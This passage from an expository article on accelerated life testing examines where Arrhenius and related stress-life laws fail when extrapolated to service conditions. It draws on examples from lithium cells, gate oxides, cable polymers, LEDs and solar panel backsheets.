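If the Arrhenius model held, the logarithm of capacity loss at a given cycle count would be linear in inverse temperature. The relationship was not linear at 250 or 400 cycles. A straight-line fit still explained 95 per cent of the variation at 250 cycles and 89 per cent at 400, but its slope, and therefore the estimated activation energy, changed with the number of cycles.

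There is a chemical reason to expect this. Above about 25 °C, the main damage in such cells comes from a film that thickens on the electrode, faster as the temperature rises. Below about 25 °C, lithium metal begins to plate onto the electrode, and cold makes this worse. A law fitted at 45 °C and 60 °C would predict that a cell in a cold garage ages very slowly, although it may be ageing through plating, which the test never produced. Like ASTM, the researchers want tests at three or more temperatures. They ask engineers to use the model only within the range they tested, and only if the activation energy stays constant.

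### What the critics and the defenders disagree about

In the 1990s Takehisa Okada, a senior general manager at Sony, told visitors from a US technology review that "we have a headache with Arrhenius". Michael Osterman repeated the phrase in Electronics Cooling in 2001, when he criticised the use of the model to design electronic products.

Since then, participants in the dispute have often conflated three claims: that the Arrhenius law describes a single chemical reaction, that it describes a particular failure mechanism, and that it describes a whole product. They often offer evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The critics named here do not object to the law for simple reactions, and Henry Eyring's theory of reaction rates gives physical grounds for a very similar law.

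The two sides agree more about particular mechanisms than the tone of the dispute suggests. Osterman himself lists several that suit the model: corrosion, the migration of metal atoms, the formation of voids, the breakdown of insulation, and the growth of metal compounds where two metals meet. He objects that the activation energies of these mechanisms vary a great deal between devices, and that some mechanisms do not start below a threshold temperature. If that threshold lies between the use and test temperatures, the model predicts failures that will not happen in use.

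Osterman also says that an error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy can change the calculated life at 60 °C by a factor of more than 30. This is true if an engineer calculates life directly from the law with every other constant fixed, as someone might do from a handbook. An accelerated life test removes most of that error, because the engineer measures life in the oven and needs only the ratio of two rates. For a test at 125 °C and use at 60 °C, an error of 0.1 eV changes the answer by a factor of about 1.8, which is still enough to turn a ten-year life into less than six years.

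Other mechanisms do not fit the model at all. Osterman names the fatigue of joints between chips and circuit boards, the loosening of spring contacts, and conducting filaments growing through a board. Wilcoxon repeats the list in 2017. Wilcoxon also counts some manufacturing defects among the failures that follow the model, while Osterman says early failures generally do not, because they come from such things as static discharge, contamination and worn drill bits.

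Joint fatigue is the most important of these exceptions, because the damage comes from changes in temperature. A board that stays at 80 °C for a year may suffer less than one that is switched on and off every day and never exceeds 60 °C. The temperature reached also matters, because metals fatigue differently above roughly 0.2 or 0.3 of their melting point. Escobar and Meeker therefore describe an extended Coffin–Manson law that includes the frequency of the cycles and an Arrhenius term for the highest temperature in each one. Engineers can thus use the Arrhenius model as part of a law for a mechanism that it could not describe alone.

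Some failure mechanisms get worse in the cold. Bensoussan cites hot-carrier damage, in which fast-moving electrons gradually degrade a transistor, as a case where a lower temperature may not improve reliability. The acceleration factor for heat would then be less than 1, so testing in an oven would slow the damage engineers wanted to see. No positive activation energy could correct for this, because a positive value always predicts faster damage at higher temperatures. JEDEC deals with the problem by specifying a second life test for 32 chips, run at 50 °C or cooler and aimed at hot-carrier damage.

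The two sides differ most on the claim about whole products. Osterman argues that electronic equipment seldom fails because individual chips wear out. Solder joints and connections wear out sooner, under ordinary temperature cycling and vibration, and a complete circuit board could not survive the tests that makers use on its chips. If he is right, even an accurate activation energy for every chip would give the wrong life for the board.

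This also affects design, because engineers who believe that every 10 °C matters may add fans, metal and weight for little or no gain in reliability. Cooling can also do harm, according to a January 2026 article in Electronics Cooling. The most active parts of a processor can produce up to ten times the average heat per unit of area. Cooling the whole chip evenly to lower the temperature of those spots overcools the less active areas and steepens the temperature gradients across the chip. Those gradients move atoms out of place and strain the materials.

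In one comparison in the article, a solder connection with a temperature gradient of 0.29 °C per micrometre lasted a tenth as long as a slightly hotter one with a gradient of 0.11. In another, temperature swings of 80 °C cut the life of a power device made with a poor solder by a factor of up to 3.7, although the device never exceeded its temperature limit. The article recommends Carbice's heat-spreading pads, so there is a commercial reason for its emphasis on gradients over average temperature. It also claims that each 10 °C above the maximum allowed temperature shortens life by a factor of only 1.2, which is doubtful. It credits this to Wilcoxon, who gives no such figure and estimates a factor of about 2 for typical electronics.

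Even so, the article supports using the Arrhenius model for one failure mode at a time, and says its most practical use is in designing accelerated life tests for new products. The critics therefore object mainly to treating temperature as a general measure of reliability. Most of their objections do not apply to an accelerated life test on a component with one known, heat-driven failure mechanism, but nearly all of them apply to an oven test of a complete appliance.

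Defenders of the model rely mainly on experience. The statistician Wayne Nelson wrote that in certain applications, such as motor insulation, if the Arrhenius relation does not fit a set of results, "the data are suspect rather than the relationship". This can be sensible when the relation has held for many similar materials, because one small test that disagrees may well reflect a faulty oven or a few odd specimens. The reasoning works for a new batch of a familiar insulation but does not support using the model for a new kind of battery, which has no such record. Escobar and Meeker, who quote Nelson, add that the model does not apply to every problem involving heat and is adequate only over a limited range of temperatures.

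Defenders can also point to results from service. The F-15E fighter supplied its electronics with air 15 °C cooler than the F-15D did. Wilcoxon cites a 1994 conference paper which found that the average time between failures then improved by at least as much as predicted by a US military handbook that used Arrhenius terms. This is evidence that cooling whole systems can help, but it is weaker evidence for the Arrhenius law itself, because two temperatures are too few to test the shape of the relation. An improvement larger than predicted also suggests that something besides the cooler air may have changed between the two aircraft. The result is compatible with the critics' complaint that the handbook predicted badly in absolute terms, since a method can predict the size of an improvement correctly even when its predicted number of failures is wrong.

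In 2007 engineers at Google reported very little correlation between higher temperatures and failure in more than 100,000 disk drives in the company's data centres. Cooler drives tended to fail more often, with a slight reversal only at the highest temperatures. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, drives at 45 °C should have failed more than twice as often as drives at 35 °C, a difference that would be hard to miss in so large a sample. Chemical reactions inside a drive may still speed up with heat as the Arrhenius model predicts, but a drive contains a motor, bearings, moving heads and a circuit board, each of which can fail in several ways. An engineer who had tested the drives in an oven and used 0.7 eV to calculate their failure rate in the data centre would have predicted a strong effect of temperature that Google did not find.

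## Laws that agree in the test and disagree at use conditions

An activation energy can be right at the oven temperatures used in a test and wrong at the service temperature, as it was for the lithium-ion cells. The second premise, that the law holds all the way down to use conditions, can fail in this way for any accelerating variable. As Escobar and Meeker warn, a test usually gives no information about errors in the law near use conditions, so two laws can fit the same results equally well and predict very different lives in service. Chip makers argued for years over a case of this kind, involving the thin insulating layers inside their transistors.

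### Two laws for one layer of oxide

In the classic design, a layer of silicon dioxide a few nanometres thick separates a transistor's controlling electrode from the silicon beneath it. Five volts across ten nanometres produce an electric field of 5 million volts per centimetre (MV/cm). Under such a field the layer slowly accumulates damage until it suddenly conducts. Engineers speed this up by raising the voltage, and then need a law that relates life to the field, E. Two laws competed:

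E model: life = A × exp(−γE) × exp(Ea/kT)

1/E model: life = τ × exp(G/E)

A, γ and G are constants that engineers estimate from the test, and τ depends on temperature. Both laws have a physical argument behind them. In the E model, the field strains the chemical bonds in the oxide, so less heat is needed to break them. The 1/E model attributes the damage to current. A strong field drives electrons through the oxide, and they create positive charges, called holes, that enter the oxide and damage it.

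The two laws can fit the same test results and still be far apart at use conditions. Suppose half the test chips fail within 1,000 seconds at 10 MV/cm and within 2.9 seconds at 12 MV/cm. Both laws can match these results exactly, with γ at about 2.9 and G at 350. So can the inverse power law that engineers use for other insulation, with an exponent of 32.

| Field (MV/cm) | Median life, E model | Median life, inverse power law | Median life, 1/E model |
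|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.9 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 11 | 54 seconds | 47 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 10 | 1,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 8 | 4 days | 15 days | 73 days |
| 7 | 73 days | 2.9 years | 104 years |
| 5 | 68 years | 136,000 years | 50 billion years |

The lifetimes predicted by the E and 1/E models differ by a factor of more than 700 million at 5 MV/cm, but by 12 seconds at 11 MV/cm, in the middle of the tested range. If the chips tested at 11 MV/cm had oxide 1 per cent thinner than the others, the stronger field would shorten their lives by about as much as the difference between the models.

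The choice of model affects the chip's design as well as the figure on its data sheet. For a median life of ten years, the maximum field is about 5.7 MV/cm under the E model and 7.3 MV/cm under the 1/E model. If a designer used the higher limit and the E model were correct, half the chips would fail in about a month.

Testing a few chips at a lower field could settle the question, while testing more at 10 and 12 MV/cm would help little. At 8 MV/cm the models' predictions differ by a factor of 18. At 7 MV/cm, half the chips fail within 73 days if the E model is right, and almost none fail in a year if the 1/E model is right. Several groups of researchers ran long tests at low fields for this reason, and the E model fitted their results better, while the 1/E model overstated life. The 1/E model often fits well at the highest fields, though, possibly because both kinds of damage happen at once.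 The current would cause most of the damage in a strong field, but it falls so steeply as the field weakens that the breaking of strained bonds would become the main cause.

The low-field tests made the E model the better supported choice for ordinary silicon dioxide layers, and it is also the cautious one, because it gives the shortest life of the three. They did not produce one law for every insulator. For the thinnest oxides, which electrons can tunnel straight through, researchers proposed a power law in voltage, and then debated how far it extends to thicker layers, the subject of *Is the power-law model applicable beyond the direct tunneling regime?*

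Newer chips also have porous insulation between their wires, and a fourth law did best for this material. *Identification of the (root E+1/E)-dependence*, a study of 28-nanometre chip structures, compared several laws with the results of low-field tests that lasted more than a year. The best predictions came from a law that was fitted at high fields and combines the square root of the field with the inverse of the field. The fit gave its two constants as 32 and 14.5. Estimating them from the insulator's electrical behaviour, without using the lifetimes, gave 31 and 14. This is much better evidence than a good fit at high stress, because the law predicted results that were not used to choose its constants, and two independent methods gave similar values for those constants.

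### Two reactions and a bent line

The same problem arises with heat. Plastics and rubbers become brittle mainly because they react with oxygen, and engineers predict how long seals and cable insulation will last by ageing samples in ovens. *Prediction of Elastomer Lifetime* (Gillen, Bernstein and Celina, 2017) describes the usual method, which is to extend an Arrhenius line down from the oven temperatures. Nuclear power stations depend on these predictions because they contain large amounts of cable that must still work in an accident after decades of service. Operators of the Swedish plants now hope to run them for up to 80 years.

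A single reaction gives a straight line on an Arrhenius plot, but two reactions that damage the material in parallel give a curve. This is because the slope at any temperature is the average of the two activation energies, weighted by each reaction's share of the damage. For the earlier pair of processes, with activation energies of 0.4 and 1.0 eV, the slope falls from 0.96 eV at 150 °C to 0.47 eV at 55 °C.

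Parallel reactions can bend the Arrhenius line in only one direction, because the reaction with the lower activation energy always accounts for a larger share of the degradation as the temperature falls. A straight line drawn through the high-temperature results will therefore overstate life at low temperature. When the steps occur in sequence, the line will understate it, so an engineer cannot predict from theory alone which error to expect in a given material.

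Measurements on cables suggest that extending a straight Arrhenius line from high test temperatures down to use temperatures can overestimate life. Gillen, Assink and Bernstein (2005), in *Nuclear Energy Plant Optimization (NEPO) Final Report on Aging and Condition Monitoring*, drew on work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that began in about 1977 and covered some 1,500 combinations of heat, radiation and time, some lasting up to five years. They judged the samples mainly by how far a strip stretched before breaking. Curved Arrhenius plots were common, and in every case the activation energy was lower at lower temperatures. Celina, Gillen and Assink, in *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction*, reviewed the evidence for curvature from two competing processes and proposed a simple way to allow for it.

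The Sandia researchers could study aging below the usual test temperatures because they also measured how much oxygen the samples consumed. Sensitive instruments can detect oxygen consumption at temperatures where a strip would take decades to become brittle. The researchers checked that oxygen consumption and loss of stretch had the same activation energy in the oven, then extended the oxygen measurements down towards room temperature.

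*Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (Jacobson and Celina, 2026) collects activation energies for several materials. A neoprene cable jacket had an activation energy of about 1.0 eV above 80 °C and 0.79 eV at 25 °C. If it fell evenly between those temperatures, a straight-line extrapolation from 80 °C would overstate life at 25 °C by a factor of about two. For EPDM rubber, the activation energy ranged from 1.22 eV down to 0.85 eV. Between 110 °C and 25 °C, the first value gives an acceleration factor of about 38,600 and the second about 1,500. The true factor would lie between them, depending on where the Arrhenius line bends.

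Other materials, including some epoxies and butyl rubber seals, gave straight or nearly straight lines down to room temperature. Jacobson and Celina know of no way to predict which materials will behave this way. Neoprene has given both straight and curved lines, and changing one additive can be enough to make the difference.

Their survey of published values shows the same trend. The average activation energy for polymer ageing was 1.04 eV, and about 13 per cent of the values were below 0.8 eV, the figure that Swedish nuclear plants assume for an unknown material. Among values from tests below 100 °C, the average was 0.85 eV and 37 per cent were below 0.8 eV. Most of these low-temperature values come from oxygen consumption, which measures a chemical change, and no general rule converts that change into loss of strength. The curvature is therefore better established for the chemistry than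 for the time at which a cable cracks.

Oven tests can also melt the crystalline parts of common cable insulation, which happens between about 80 °C and 120 °C. The molten polymer tolerates damage better than the solid, so a cable tested at 137 °C may last longer than the law for the solid material predicts. Very hot samples can also use up oxygen at the surface before it reaches the interior, so they age unevenly, whereas a cable at service temperature usually ages throughout.

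The rule that life halves for every 10 °C rise can also agree with an Arrhenius line at test temperatures and diverge from it at use temperatures. Suppose a plastic survives one day at 140 °C. The rule and an Arrhenius line with an activation energy of 0.83 eV give lives within about a third of each other at every temperature down to 60 °C. At 20 °C, Jacobson and Celina calculate 38 years from the Arrhenius line and 11 from the rule. The rule gives a curved Arrhenius plot because the activation energy it implies falls as temperature falls. A few oven results between 100 °C and 140 °C, with ordinary scatter, could not show which law a material follows.

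### Why more data can give a precise wrong answer

An ordinary confidence interval, like the one for Device-A, is calculated assuming the law is correct and covers only chance variation between units, so it does not account for this error.

In the oxide example, if the standard deviation of the logarithm of life is 0.85 and the laboratory tests 20 chips at each of the two fields, the E model gives a median life at 5 MV/cm of 68 years, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 14 to 340 years. With 1,000 chips at each field, the interval shrinks to between 54 and 86 years. Fitting the 1/E model to the same 2,000 chips gives an interval of 31 billion to 82 billion years. The extra chips narrow both models' intervals, but the two estimates are still more than 700 million times apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 25,000.

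A test of fit would not help, because a law with two constants can always be made to fit data from two stress levels. The third level that ASTM recommends makes a check possible, but the check is weak if all three levels are close together. Even a clear pass supports the law only within the range tested.

### Changing the law to see what happens

Since the test results can't show which law is right, engineers can try several and see how much the answer changes. Evans recommended this kind of sensitivity analysis in 1991, and Escobar and Meeker describe one for a steel spring. The laboratory compressed springs repeatedly at 12 combinations of compression distance, processing temperature and manufacturing method, and stopped after 5 million cycles, with some springs unbroken. The engineers wanted to know how many cycles it would take for a tenth of the springs to fail at a compression of 20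 thousandths of an inch.

Fatigue engineers normally assume a power law, in which the logarithm of life falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the load. The analysts replaced the logarithm with a family of curves. If X is the compression distance, they made the logarithm of life a straight line in

W = (X^λ − 1)/λ

where λ is a number that the analyst chooses. As λ approaches 0, W becomes the logarithm of X, which gives the power law. With λ = 1, log life is a straight line in X itself. The analysts fitted the model again for each value of λ from −1 to 2 and recorded the predicted life each time.

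The three laws for oxide also belong to this family. If X is the electric field, λ = 1 gives the E model, λ = 0 the inverse power law and λ = −1 the 1/E model. Engineers choosing between models such as E and 1/E can therefore vary λ continuously from one to the other and see where the choice starts to matter.

For the springs, the power law predicted 900 million cycles and λ = 1 predicted 84 million. The test results fitted best with λ close to 0, which agrees with the usual practice for fatigue. Values close to 1 were less plausible, but the results could not rule them out. The two predictions are about 180 and 17 times as long as the test.

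The engineers had seen the same type of failure in similar materials, and from that experience, not from the test, they thought that λ was near 0 and almost certainly below 1. They could therefore design for λ = 1 and expect the design to be conservative. They had calculated that the choice of λ could change the predicted life by a factor of more than ten. Varying λ does not account for a sudden change of mechanism, such as a polymer melting, because the family contains only smooth curves.

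Cable researchers use a related method that needs no family of curves, calculating how wrong the activation energy would have to be for the cable to fail too soon. Jacobson and Celina quote a case from the Sandia report in which a polyolefin insulation was still serviceable after 11 years at 99 °C. Its ageing rate between 99 °C and 109 °C implied an activation energy of 0.79 eV and a life of 470 years at 50 °C. The 470-year estimate need not be accurate. For the life to fall below 60 years, the activation energy would have to average only 0.34 eV between 99 °C and 50 °C, far below anything the researchers considered realistic. An ethylene-propylene rubber had a smaller margin. Its predicted life was about 300 years, and an average of 0.58 eV would reduce it to 60. The lowest value Jacobson and Celina list for that type of rubber is 0.65 eV.

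### How large an acceleration factor can engineers trust?

Evans put the limit on the acceleration factor at about 10, and added that much larger factors tend to involve "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Many industries go far beyond his limit. Chip makers routinely use a factor of 78, and JEDEC's figures for memory cells that lose charge give 939. Swedish nuclear plants allow up to 250. A 1974 American standard let engineers represent 40 years of service at a nuclear plant with as little as 100 hours in an oven, a factor of about 3,500.

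The phrase about arithmetic fits the oxide example, where every figure in the table follows correctly from its law but the factor of two million between 10 and 5 MV/cm is only as reliable as the E model. But a limit of 10 for every product is too crude, because the same factor can involve very different temperature extrapolations. From a use temperature of 55 °C, a mechanism with an activation energy of 1.2 eV reaches a factor of 10 at 74 °C, while one with 0.4 eV needs 119 °C. The second test is much more likely to cross a melting point or introduce another reaction. Jacobson and Celina discuss a maximum test temperature for each type of polymer as a more rational limit than a single factor, though additives and processing would make it hard to set.

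A larger factor is reasonable if tests have checked the law for the mechanism in question over most of the range between test and use conditions, as the year-long tests did for porous insulation. Long-standing practice is weaker support, because most people replace a computer well before its chips wear out, and nobody may ever notice that a maker overstated a chip's life.

For cables of unknown composition, Jacobson and Celina consider the Swedish limit of 250 at the edge of what they could justify today. They recommend a factor of no more than 100, an assumed activation energy of 0.73 eV and a test temperature of at most 120 °C. A test for 50 years of service would then take six months instead of ten weeks. Nuclear plant owners helped to pay for the study, but its advice would make their testing slower and more expensive, so it is hard to attribute the advice to their interests. Evans's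 limit would require five years. The longest Sandia tests came close to it, since 7 to 11 years at 99 °C need a factor of less than 10 to represent 50 years at 50 °C. Plant owners who plan decades ahead can run such tests, but the satellite builders, who have eight months, cannot.

Extrapolation is weakest when the test uses a single, very high stress. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) examines a practice in which engineers run a few units at one extreme level, see no failures and claim to have demonstrated a certain reliability in normal use. Results at one level cannot show how life changes with stress, so the claim depends entirely on a relation that the engineers assumed before the test.

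### Where to put the units

*Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) treats extrapolation as the central concern. Test planners can reduce extrapolation by using lower stress levels, which are closer to use conditions and less likely to introduce a new failure mechanism, but the test then takes longer. The usual advice, as with Device-A, is to put the most units at the lower levels. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list testing equal numbers at every level as a common mistake.

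The generator insulation test had 15 specimens at each of five stress levels. All 15 failed at 220 volts per millimetre, but only 3 failed at 190 and none at 170. Some specimens have to stay at the highest level, because widely separated levels determine the slope more precisely. But several of those at 220 would have been more useful at 190, where any extra failures would have been closer to the stress on the generator bars in service.

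## Failures that high stress creates and service does not

The highest stress level in a test helps determine the slope of the law, but it can also cause failures that normal use never would. The third premise, that the failures seen under stress also occur in service, then no longer holds. Escobar and Meeker warn that engineers who don't recognise these extraneous failures can reach seriously wrong conclusions. A product may look worse than it is or, less obviously, far better.

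### How extra stress starts a new process

Stress usually speeds up processes already under way, but some processes start only past a threshold. Many plastics have a glass transition temperature, above which their long molecules can move more freely and the stiff material turns rubbery. If that temperature lies between the use and test temperatures, the test is in effect done on a different material.

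Metals have a threshold for load, called the yield point. A steel spring returns to its original length after a light compression, but past its yield point it stays deformed, and repeated loads then damage it in a different way. For moisture, the limit is the most water vapour that any climate produces, which a hot, humid test chamber can exceed.

### The LED study

The LED study ran units at two currents and six temperatures to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamperes (mA). Because no unit dimmed to 60 per cent of its initial light during the test, the analysts had to estimate when each would. They found that the loss of light grew roughly in proportion to the square root of time. A unit that had lost 20 per cent after 2,000 hours, for example, would lose 40 per cent after about 8,000. The analysts treated the estimated times as failure times and fitted a lognormal distribution to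 them, with the Arrhenius model for temperature and a power law for current.

The analysts left out the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 mA, where a new failure mode had led engineers to physically impossible lifetime estimates.

A single test temperature that triggers a new failure mechanism can make the predicted service life far too long. Suppose the real mechanism has an activation energy of 0.6 eV and a median life of 1,000 hours at 90 °C. At 130 °C the median should be about 150 hours, but a new mechanism destroys the units ten times sooner. An engineer who draws a line through the two results gets an activation energy of 1.33 eV and predicts a median life of about 2,800 years at 20 °C, when the true figure is 11 years. The early failures at 130 °C make the line steeper, so it predicts a longer life at low temperatures.

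Leaving out results because they spoil a fit is normally bad practice, but the analysts had a separate reason, since the engineers had determined that a different failure mode was at work. The usual remedy is to treat units with the new failure as censored. This is harder with light output because a drop in an LED's brightness does not show which process caused it.

### The interaction term and its saddle point

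Analysts of related LED data tried to fit the high-stress results better by making the law more flexible. Escobar and Meeker trace the example to Pascual, Meeker and Escobar (2006), in *Accelerated Life Test Models and Data Analysis*. The law had the form

log(life) = a + b·x + c·y + d·x·y

where x is 11,605 divided by absolute temperature, y is the logarithm of the current, and a, b, c and d are constants. Without the last term this is Black's law. The last term, called an interaction, lets the effect of heat depend on the current. The activation energy is then b + d·y, which changes as the current changes.

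Suppose such a fit gives an activation energy of 0.6 eV at 40 mA and 0.2 eV at 30 mA. The same formula then gives zero at 26 mA and −0.36 eV at 20 mA. A negative activation energy means cooling shortens life, so the law predicts that at 20 mA a unit at 20 °C lasts about a twelfth as long as one at 80 °C.

The equation can also take this form, where L, x₀ and y₀ are constants:

log(life) = L + d·(x − x₀)·(y − y₀)

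If d is positive, as in this example, the test has x below x₀ because the units are hot, and y above y₀ because the current is high. The product of the two brackets is negative, so log life is below L. As the heat and current decrease, the product approaches zero and the predicted life rises. Once x and y have passed x₀ and y₀, both brackets have changed sign, so the product is negative again and the predicted life falls. (x₀, y₀) is a saddle point, where the graph of the function is shaped like a mountain pass.

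In the LED analysis, the saddle point lay between the test conditions and normal use, where there were no data. The law therefore correctly predicted longer life at lower stress within the tested range, but it predicted a shorter life in normal use than in the test. A process that starts only when heat and current are both high would look like an interaction between them, so an interaction term that improves the fit at the harsh settings can be a sign of a failure that the high stress created.

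Analysts can also create an interaction by choosing the wrong variables, as with vapour pressure in corrosion tests. Entering total voltage instead of volts per millimetre creates one in insulation tests, because the effect of each volt then depends on the insulation's thickness. Escobar and Meeker conclude that simple models with the right shape have generally been more useful than elaborate ones with many constants.

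### Damp heat and solar panels

The backsheet of a solar panel is a layered plastic film that keeps out the weather and insulates the electrical parts, usually for a warranted 25 to 30 years. Many have a polyester core. Panels must pass a damp-heat test of 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 per cent relative humidity before they go on sale, and some laboratories run the test for much longer.

Uličná, Arnold and colleagues, in *Material characterization of seven photovoltaic backsheets using seven accelerated test conditions*, aged seven kinds of backsheet for up to 4,000 hours. Three had polyester cores. At 85 °C these began to weaken by 1,000 hours and had lost all their strength by 3,000, and the polyester crumbled when the researchers tried to cut samples from small test panels. The same humidity did much less damage at lower temperatures:

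| Temperature, at 85 per cent humidity | Strength lost by polyester backsheets | Hours at 85 °C equivalent to 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | All, by 3,000 hours | 4,000 |
| 65 °C | Less than 25 per cent | 310 |
| 45 °C | Less than 5 per cent | 17 |

The damage comes from hydrolysis, in which water splits the polyester's long molecules. The fragments then pack into crystals and the film becomes brittle. According to Kempe, a researcher at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, polyester is brittle once water has broken about 0.55 per cent of the bonds it can attack.

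Uličná and colleagues attribute the difference between 65 °C and 85 °C to polyester's glass transition at about 80 °C, below which they say hydrolysis is limited. Arrhenius acceleration alone might also explain it. The last column of the table assumes that the Arrhenius model holds throughout, with the activation energy they cite, 129 kilojoules per mole (1.34 eV). On that assumption, 4,000 hours at 65 °C do no more damage than about 310 hours at 85 °C, so an engineer would expect little loss of strength at 65 °C even without a threshold. These results therefore cannot show whether the hottest test started a new process or greatly accelerated an old one.

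The water in the test chamber is a clearer problem. Air at 85 °C and 85 per cent relative humidity holds 298 grams of water per cubic metre, while the highest level recorded outdoors is 40 grams. A panel in strong sun can reach 80 °C, but even the dampest air on record would have a relative humidity below 15 per cent at that temperature. Pickett (2013), of General Electric's research laboratory, reports that polyester film hydrolyses at a rate that depends on the square of its water content, which follows relative humidity. A fall in relative humidity from 85 to 15 per cent would therefore slow the reaction by a factor of about 32 at the same temperature.

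*Evaluation of Temperature and Humidity on PV Module Component Degradation* (2013) combined the known rate of hydrolysis with climate records and calculated that the damp-heat test is equivalent to hundreds or even thousands of years of hydrolysis outdoors. The test can therefore cause a failure that would not occur during a module's service life, even though the same reaction takes place outdoors. Engineers who applied the correct acceleration factor for hydrolysis would predict a life of centuries and ignore the failure. Treating a backsheet that is brittle after 3,000 hours in the test as a sign of what will happen in 25 years outdoors is a mistake.

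Gambogi (2013), in *Performance and durability of photovoltaic backsheets and comparison to outdoor performance*, found no loss of mechanical properties in panels that had been in service on the humid Japanese island of Miyako, but large losses after 2,000 and 3,000 hours of damp heat. He concluded that 1,000 hours of damp heat is enough to match even the harshest humid climates, and that longer tests lead to "degradation mechanisms not observed in the field".

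Gambogi worked for DuPont, which sells a protective film for polyester-core backsheets, and shorter damp-heat tests favor that product. Uličná and colleagues had less reason to agree with him. Two of them worked for Endurans Solar, which was developing backsheets without polyester cores, and one new backsheet without polyester kept its strength in the test that destroyed the polyester ones. They still judged the test unlikely to represent service. They also note that polyester-core backsheets have lasted more than 30 years in moderate climates, which is better evidence than a few panels from one island.

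Polyester backsheets have also failed in the field. Gambogi describes a Japanese panel with an all-polyester backsheet whose outer layer had lost all its strength after nine years. Its molecules were less than half as long as those of the layer beneath, which had kept 62 per cent of the strength of new polyester. Gambogi lists ultraviolet light and moisture as likely causes. Damp heat attacks the core, but this damage was concentrated on the exposed side, which suggests that light caused much of it. The Japanese backsheet and those that fail in damp heat both end up brittle, so an engineer who compared only the failure mode might think that the damp-heat test had reproduced the failure in Japan.

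Other tests in the study by Uličná and colleagues caused failures by changing the part's surroundings. A test combining ultraviolet light with a fine water spray wore material off all seven backsheets. The researchers know of no substantial erosion like this on working panels, whose backs seldom face the rain. In one backsheet, the layer facing the solar cells cracked under ultraviolet light when the researchers tested the film alone, but not inside the small panels, where other parts shielded it.

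### Checking that the mechanism is unchanged

The most direct check is to examine each failed unit and find out why it failed. Uličná and colleagues saw that the polyester core broke into irregular pieces after damp heat, but along a straight edge when new or after ultraviolet exposure. A strength measurement would not have shown that difference. Failure analysis takes time and skill, and it shows only what happened in the test, so engineers still need to know how units fail in service.

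For that, they compare test failures with units returned from the field. Gambogi used infrared light to identify chemical changes in polyester from a laboratory test with ultraviolet light and water spray, and in polyester from a panel that had spent six years in Arizona. Both showed the same sign of polyester breakdown, which is good evidence that the test had reproduced at least part of the outdoor chemistry. But a new product has no returns, and by the time a panel comes back after 20 years, its maker may have long since changed the materials. Uličná and colleagues also have samples of their backsheets ageing outdoors in New Mexico and Florida, but such samples take years to produce results.

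Engineers can also compare the spread of lifetimes at each stress level, because a change may mean that a second failure mechanism is mixed in with the first. This check is weak when only a few units are tested, and Nelson (1990) notes in *Accelerated Testing* that major decisions rest on life test data "often from a few units".

Suppose a laboratory runs ten units to failure at each of two temperatures, and the true spread of log life, σ, is 50 per cent larger at the higher temperature. The usual statistical test for unequal spreads, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, would detect the difference about one time in five. If σ were twice as large at the higher temperature, the test would miss the difference half the time. With 50 units at each temperature, it would detect a 50 per cent difference about four times in five. These figures assume that every unit fails, and the test would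 detect the difference less often if many units survived.

Finding no significant difference in spread in a small test is almost no evidence that the mechanism is unchanged. Even a large test could mislead, because two different mechanisms can have the same spread. Opening ten failed units and finding the same corroded joint in each is much stronger evidence than comparing spreads.

When failed units don't show whether the same failure would occur in service, engineers can make the test milder. Kempe (2013), in *Understanding the Temperature and Humidity Environment Inside a PV Module*, recommends testing at a humidity closer to what the panel will meet in use, because the prediction then depends less on knowing exactly how water affects the damage. However, a milder test may produce little damage in 4,000 hours, as the small losses at 65 °C in the backsheet study show.

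### Whether every failure is worth fixing

Some engineers object that it hardly matters whether a failure would occur in service, because any failure under stress reveals a weak point that the maker should fix. One, quoted in Electronic Design's *Test-In Quality With HALT*, says that failures caused by stress beyond a product's specification "typically are valid failure modes" that would appear in the field. Units vary in strength and in how their owners treat them, so a joint that breaks at twice the normal vibration in a good prototype may break at normal vibration in a badly made unit.

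The argument holds for a joint that high stress breaks in the same way as normal use would, but not for a plastic clip that melts at 120 °C in a product that never exceeds 60 °C, because ordinary variation between units would not lower the melting point that far. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from Nelson's book of a costly effort to remove a failure mode that high stress had induced and that would never have occurred in use. They advise engineers to find the root cause of each failure and decide whether it could happen in service before they change the design. A maker may reasonably skip that step if the change costs a few pence, but should still leave the failure out of any calculation of life in normal use.

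False failures can also lead buyers to a worse product. Uličná and colleagues tested several backsheets, including a polyamide type that has cracked after only a few years on working panels. The polyamide became less tough in every test but kept more than half its tensile strength through 4,000 hours of damp heat, while the polyester backsheets lost all of theirs. A buyer who ranked the backsheets by tensile strength after the damp heat test would have chosen the polyamide over a polyester type with a 30-year record.

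## Failures in service that accelerated tests miss

High stress can also hide the failure that will end a product's life. The fourth premise, that the test reveals every service failure, was false for the polyamide solar backsheets, which kept much of their strength in damp heat but cracked on working panels. A failure can stay hidden if another one destroys the test units first.

### How one failure hides another

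Suppose a component runs at 55 °C in service, and an engineer tests 50 of them at 125 °C for 2,000 hours. Two mechanisms, A and B, can destroy it, and heat speeds up A much more than B:

| Mechanism | Activation energy | Median life at 125 °C | Acceleration factor | Median life at 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 eV | 1,000 hours | 501 | 57 years |
| B | 0.3 eV | 5,000 hours | 6.5 | 3.7 years |

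If lives are lognormal with a σ of 0.5 for both mechanisms, A destroys about 46 of the 50 units during the test. B destroys a unit only if it acts before A does and before the test ends, which happens to about 1 unit in 170, so the chance that B destroys none of the 50 is about three in four. In that case, an engineer who fitted the results would find a clean distribution with one cause of failure. If he also knew A's activation energy, he would predict that about one unit in 4,000 fails within ten years of service, but about 98 per cent would fail, nearly all of them from B.

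Sorting the failures by cause does not solve the problem if B destroyed no units. An engineer who knew about B could treat each unit that A destroyed as censored for B, but would learn only that B's median life at 125 °C was probably more than about 2,800 hours. That bound is equivalent to two years at 55 °C if B's activation energy is 0.3 eV and to 160 years if it is 1.0 eV, and the engineer cannot measure the activation energy without B failures.

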